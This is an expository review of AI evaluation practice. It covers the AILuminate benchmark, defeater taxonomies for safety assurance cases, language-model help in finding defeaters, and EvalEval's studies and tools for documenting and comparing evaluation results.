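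In late 2026, version 1.0 still appears to be the current safety test, with public results in English and French. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, an undated overview, reports that 109 models have been tested across the AILuminate family. Tests for AI agents are still in development, so the safety grade covers chat but not the long tasks that many models now carry out. MLCommons is nevertheless promoting the benchmark to businesses. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, to give companies evidence that AI systems are reliable.

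### Defeaters in assurance cases

A regulator deciding whether a drone can fly over a town needs to know why its test results show that it is safe, not just the grade that summarizes them. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim in the argument, and engineers often write it as a sentence beginning with "unless".

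Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched two decades of research for published examples of defeaters. Few safety cases are public, and many of the papers they found had no defeaters, so they ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two of the researchers labelled the defeaters independently, and the team merged overlapping labels into seven categories. The examples below are based on theirs.

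| Category | Example for a drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Two one-minute flights are the only evidence that the battery will last eight minutes |
| Contextual | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Evidence validity | The tests of maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements engineering | The design does not require diagnostics to check the radio |
| Structural | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
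| Adversarial | Someone jams the radio signal |
| Uncertainty | Something nobody foresaw makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

In an invented example, a developer claims that a drone has enough charge for an eight-minute flight. The battery monitor shows 60%, and two one-minute test flights used 5% each, so the developer expects to use 40%. An analyst working through the categories would first object that extrapolating from two short flights is a hasty generalization. The developer then flies several full-length tests and finds that they use 48%.

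The analyst then turns to contextual defeaters and asks whether someone has misconfigured the monitor. If it reads ten points too high, the real charge is 50% and the margin is only two points, which a headwind could use up. The developer responds by adding a calibration check, a wind limit and a minimum charge of 75%. The claim now holds only under those conditions, but the evidence for it is much better.

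The categories overlap. A doubt about wind, for example, could come under context, evidence or uncertainty, depending on how an analyst words it. This matters little in a checklist meant to help analysts notice problems, but it would make counts of defeaters by category unreliable. Gohar and colleagues tried the taxonomy on a new assurance case for a system that authorizes drone flights but left user studies for later, so it is unclear whether analysts find more defeaters with the list than without it. They also recognize that a fixed list could discourage analysts from looking for new kinds of problem.

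### CoDefeater and later work

Finding defeaters takes time and imagination, and people who have built a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Lutz and two colleagues tested whether a language model could help. They gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, one claim at a time from two assurance cases, without examples or background on the systems. The case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams had 103 known defeaters, and the case for a drone battery had 20.

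In both cases, the model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17 (14%) altogether. Many of these were doubts about an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor.

For the drone, further prompting produced five new defeaters that the team considered realistic, including birds attacking the aircraft. The model also repeated itself and suggested far-fetched problems such as budget constraints. The main results measure how many known defeaters the model found, but do not measure how much time an analyst would lose on useless ones.

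Later research suggests that judging the output is difficult. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters for CERN's system and a car's cruise control. The experts scored how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason for concern. Their agreement was low, reaching at most 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same score for the reasons in the cruise-control case 56% of the time, about what chance would produce. Two reviewers in CoDefeater had reached 0.81, but they had the easier task of matching answers to a known list.

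Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating, using defeaters that the experts had agreed on. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms, was 0.84, but this is little evidence of how well it would rate disputed defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Odu and others, which found AI-generated assurance cases "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without human involvement.

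### Choosing a taxonomy, and the confusion of risks with harms

AILuminate's categories need fixed boundaries because MLCommons uses them to compare products, and changing a definition could change a grade. The defeater taxonomy can be looser because an analyst uses it to look for weaknesses in one argument. The two could be used together. If a company cited a grade of Very Good as evidence that a chatbot was safe for teenagers, an analyst could object that the test included no long conversations (evidence validity), that the company had since changed the chatbot's instructions (contextual), or that users would share jailbreaks (adversarial).

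Neither taxonomy is designed for recording what developers disclose about social impact. For a 2026 study of those disclosures, Gohar and co-authors chose the seven base-system categories of the social impact framework over AILuminate's, which they considered too detailed for the purpose. AILuminate's coverage seems at least as good a reason for the choice, since it has separate categories for violent and sex-related crimes but none for energy use, costs or working conditions.

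Pownall and Kanayama criticize many AI taxonomies for confusing risks with harms. An answer that explains how to run a scam is a hazard, and the victim's lost savings are the harm. The risk depends on how likely that loss is and how severe it would be. The criticism applies to version 0.5, in which Vidgen and colleagues define harm and hazard separately but then write of "the harm that is caused by the models' response (i.e., the hazard)". They also call their grades levels of risk, although the grades measure only how often a model gives unsafe answers.

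It applies less to AILuminate 1.0. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish all three terms, say that the taxonomy was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm, and use grades from Poor to Excellent. But they still call AILuminate a "risk and reliability" benchmark, and MLCommons says on its website that the benchmark evaluates "the level of potential harm". The scoring does not support that description, because it counts tax advice without a disclaimer and help with a nerve agent as one violation each.

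The defeater taxonomy does not classify harms, so the criticism does not apply directly, but there is a similar objection. Rohlinger and colleagues report that Graydon argued in 2025 that some researchers had redefined defeaters as hazards or failures, which are different from flaws in reasoning, and that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. Gohar's taxonomy includes both flaws in reasoning, such as a circular argument, and failures, such as a battery that comes loose in flight. Including failures is reasonable because a failure the developer has overlooked undermines the claim that the drone is safe. But engineers should find most failures through ordinary hazard analysis, before anyone writes the safety argument.

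## Evaluating the evaluations, 2024 to 2026

On 15 December 2024, Gohar and eleven other researchers held a workshop in Vancouver on how to judge AI evaluations. It was part of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Evaleval*, a website note from September, Gohar (2024) lists as fellow organisers Irene Solaiman and Zeerak Talat, who led the social impact framework. The workshop's description, *Evaluating Evaluations* by Ghosh, Gohar and colleagues, says that NeurIPS had persuaded more authors to consider the harm their research might do, but there was no standard way to assess it. It adds that researchers were publishing new tests without a common way to document what each was good for, and that some kinds of impact had far more tests than others.

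The organisers asked for very short "tiny papers". EvalEval's *Accepted Papers* (2024) lists 29, including nine given as talks. The talks covered ethics, evaluation across media and cultures, and systematic methods. After each group of talks, the participants split up to discuss set questions. According to the workshop slides by Ghosh, Talat and colleagues, these included who should run evaluations, whether to retire a test when values change, and how to avoid "death by a thousand taxonomies". Several of the organisers had helped write a taxonomy, so the last question applied to their own work.

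One talk presented AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark that takes its risk categories from regulations and policies, whereas MLCommons relied on experts and earlier taxonomies to set its categories. The poster *Is ETHICS about ethics?* examined whether a benchmark measures what it is named for. Another talk addressed that problem in general.

### Defining a concept before measuring it

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI researchers often build a test before they have decided what it should measure. Social scientists have long faced this problem with contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. The paper borrows a method from two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, that has four levels. For "demeaning text", they are:

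1. The background concept, which is everything people might mean by demeaning text.
2. The systematized concept, an explicit definition that refers to things an observer can find. Here it is a list of patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease.
3. The measurement instrument, such as a program trained to recognise those patterns, or instructions for human annotators.
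4. The measurements, which record whether each output contains a pattern.

Wallach and colleagues criticize AI researchers for tending to go straight from the first level to the third. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests for stereotypes. Both relied on online workers who had only a broad definition of a stereotype and had to fill in the rest themselves. Two workers could therefore apply contradictory ideas of a stereotype, and readers could not tell this from the final score.

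Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers compare a group to animals and 30 others contain slurs. A team using the list above would report that 1% of the answers are demeaning, while a team that also counted slurs would report 4%, and both could have a perfect classifier. *Position* by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), a longer version of the argument, mentions the omission of slurs as a fault that a colleague might notice on reading the definition. Someone who had only the classifier might never notice it.

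An explicit definition also lets people who don't build AI systems join the debate about it. Gohar and Talat objected that affected communities have too little say in evaluation, and this is a practical step towards changing that. But the two sides may still disagree. A social media company may prefer to define hate speech as speech that promotes violence, while a vulnerable group may prefer to define it as speech that denies the group's basic standing. Wallach and colleagues want both to take part in the debate but don't explain how to resolve their disagreement.

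An explicit definition can also be bad, like AILuminate's disclaimer rule for specialized advice, but readers can at least see what is wrong with it. Wallach and colleagues expect their method to expose such flaws more often than it fixes them, and they warn that better measurement will not automatically produce better policy.

### The coalition and its study of reporting

The workshop's last session was about forming a coalition, which became EvalEval, short for "Evaluating Evaluations". Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the non-profit research group EleutherAI host it. EvalEval says it has three working groups, for research, infrastructure and organization. By 2026, its community had more than 500 people by its own count. Another workshop took place in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing.

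Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and Jenny Chim led the coalition's main study of social impact, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Gohar is one of six "top contributors", who helped design the method, collect the evidence and write the first draft.

The team collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Sixteen volunteers scored them on the framework's seven base-system categories. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. For energy use and financial costs, a report could also get 1 for technical details that might let a reader estimate them, such as the type of chip. When two volunteers scored the same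 item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

Developers averaged 0.77 when reporting on their own models (first-party evaluation), and everyone else averaged 2.64 (third-party evaluation). Only 15 of the 186 release reports, or 8.06%, mentioned the labour of data workers and content moderators. No third party reported on it, which fits the warning in the framework that the evidence is in company records.

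Reporting also declined. The table groups the study's quarterly averages for release reports into longer periods.

| Release date | Models | Environment | Bias | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| January to June 2025 | 36 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.66 |

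The recovery in the third quarter of 2025 came mainly from bias, sensitive content and privacy, while environmental reporting kept falling. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few careful reports could account for the improvement.

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting also declined within companies, so the arrival of new developers who report little can't be the only reason the averages fell. Meta described its bias tests well for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

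### Why developers report less

The team interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at companies. One company employee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the firm played it down because of the political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. A university researcher gave a more technical reason, saying that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for it don't exist. Several interviewees said sensitive content got more attention because toxic output embarrasses companies and is easier to measure.

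These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The interviewers showed people charts of the trends and then asked why they were happening, so some answers may be guesses about the industry rather than accounts of decisions the interviewees had seen. The team found its interviewees through its own contacts, and all ten worked in North America or Europe.

The decline in environmental reporting is the hardest to excuse. Developers had published energy figures in 2022, so a lack of methods can't be the whole explanation. But they do face some real obstacles. One interviewee said that computing providers may refuse to reveal where a data centre is, which makes its emissions hard to work out.

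Reuel and colleagues recommend standard templates, legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and more access and money for independent evaluators. Templates would help willing developers but would have little effect on a company that runs these tests only if, in one interviewee's words, they "directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

### How much of the gap is real?

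The comparison between 0.77 and 2.64 is unfair. The team found third-party papers by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias counted towards bias and lost no points for leaving out energy use, whereas a release report got a zero for every category it left out. The team also kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search, and peer reviewers expect authors to explain their methods.

The study's tables allow a closer comparison:

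| Results included | Average score |
|---|---|
| Release reports, with silence counted as 0 | 0.56 |
| All developers' results, including later ones | 0.77 |
| Release reports, only where they cover the topic | about 1.7 |
| Developers' later results | about 2 |
| Third parties | 2.64 |

Excluding cases where nothing was reported cuts the gap in detail between release reports and third-party evaluations by more than half, from 2.1 points to about 0.9. The gap is even smaller for results that developers publish later, often in a document devoted to the subject. Third parties do seem to give more detail, but much of the 2.1-point difference comes from comparing general launch documents with specialised research.

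Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the developer, its country and the year. The model uses the same zeros, so it cannot remove this problem. They write that the gap persists in all seven categories, but their results support this for only six. The exception is moderation labour, where there were no third-party scores to compare and the estimate is close to zero with a very wide margin of error.

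The term "third-party" also needs care. Of the 248 later sources, 211 are wholly third-party, 17 contain only developers' reports on their own models, and 20 contain a developer's reports on both its own models and other companies' models. The team counted the results for other companies' models as third-party, although competitors are not neutral evaluators.

The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is. A detailed account of a stereotype test could get a 3 even if the test has no clear definition of a stereotype. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, yet in their abstract they call third-party coverage "more rigorous", which the scores can't show.

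None of this improves the developers' record, because the simplest counts don't depend on third parties. Of the 186 release reports, 67% had no evaluation of bias, 59% had nothing on environmental impact and 83% had nothing on privacy. Half had no evaluation of sensitive content, the best-covered category. Some developers published results later, but by then people may already have chosen the model. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after its release.

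Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors closer access in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether the assessors' work will cover social impact. Reuel and colleagues had excluded earlier reports involving two of the assessors, METR and Apollo Research, because those reports dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

### Every Eval Ever

Even published results may be hard to find or compare. Two papers from June 2026 describe the coalition's infrastructure projects, which address this problem. Gohar is one of nearly 50 authors on each paper and led neither.

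*Every Eval Ever* by Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) presents a shared format for evaluation results and a public database that uses it. Each record includes who ran the test, the model tested, the software and settings used, and how to read the score, since 0.31 may be good on a toxicity test but poor on a coding test. It can also include the model's individual answers. By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

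For example, LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores differ because they came from different testing software, HELM for the higher and lm-eval-harness for the lower. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model was much weaker than its developer had said. Every Eval Ever stores the two scores as separate records, each naming its software, and leaves the reader to decide whether they are comparable.

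Individual answers can reveal mistakes that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with HELM's official records. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia answered and got a low score above zero. The official zero therefore came from a fault in running the model, and made a weak model look slightly worse than it was.

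The database lacks information that nobody recorded. About 99% of its results don't identify the online service that ran the model, although the same model can behave differently on different services. Roughly 70% of the results come from a single source, alphaXiv, and research papers often leave such details out.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describes a website that combines these records with information about the benchmarks and models. It shows readers whether they could repeat a test, how well the documentation explains the benchmark, who reported the result, and whether other people got a similar score. It lists missing settings by name for specialists and describes them to other readers in plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The site doesn't grade developers, and EvalEval's *A reporting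 layer for AI evaluations* describes gaps in reporting as data.

The card for OpenAI's GPT-5 covers 213 results from 19 organisations. OpenAI reported 27 of them and others reported 186. For 202 results, or 95%, the record lacks at least one of two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random answers are, and the maximum answer length. Three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and a buyer who saw only one of those scores would not know that they varied.

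The same pattern holds across the wider results, where about 96.5% lack at least one basic setting and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and a third party had published results. Third parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported none. This is a better comparison than the earlier reporting study made, since both sides tested the same model on the same benchmark. But a figure of exactly zero is suspicious. The software that builds the database may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere, and users can't adjust the temperature of some reasoning models.

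The finding that benchmarks are poorly documented is weaker. Reuel and colleagues point to the median benchmark, which has only 10.7% of the information the site checks for. But the site takes most of this information from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description there. On the GPT-5 card, benchmarks with a description score 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The low median therefore mainly reflects that two-thirds of the benchmarks are not yet in the collection. A field on the site may be blank because a developer did not disclose the information, or only because nobody has entered it.

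Both projects grew out of a workshop on social impact, but most of the results they hold are about other things. Nearly all of the 25 most-reported benchmarks in Every Eval Ever test abilities such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. A better format for scores also does little to fill the gap in evidence on moderation labour, which concerns pay and working conditions.
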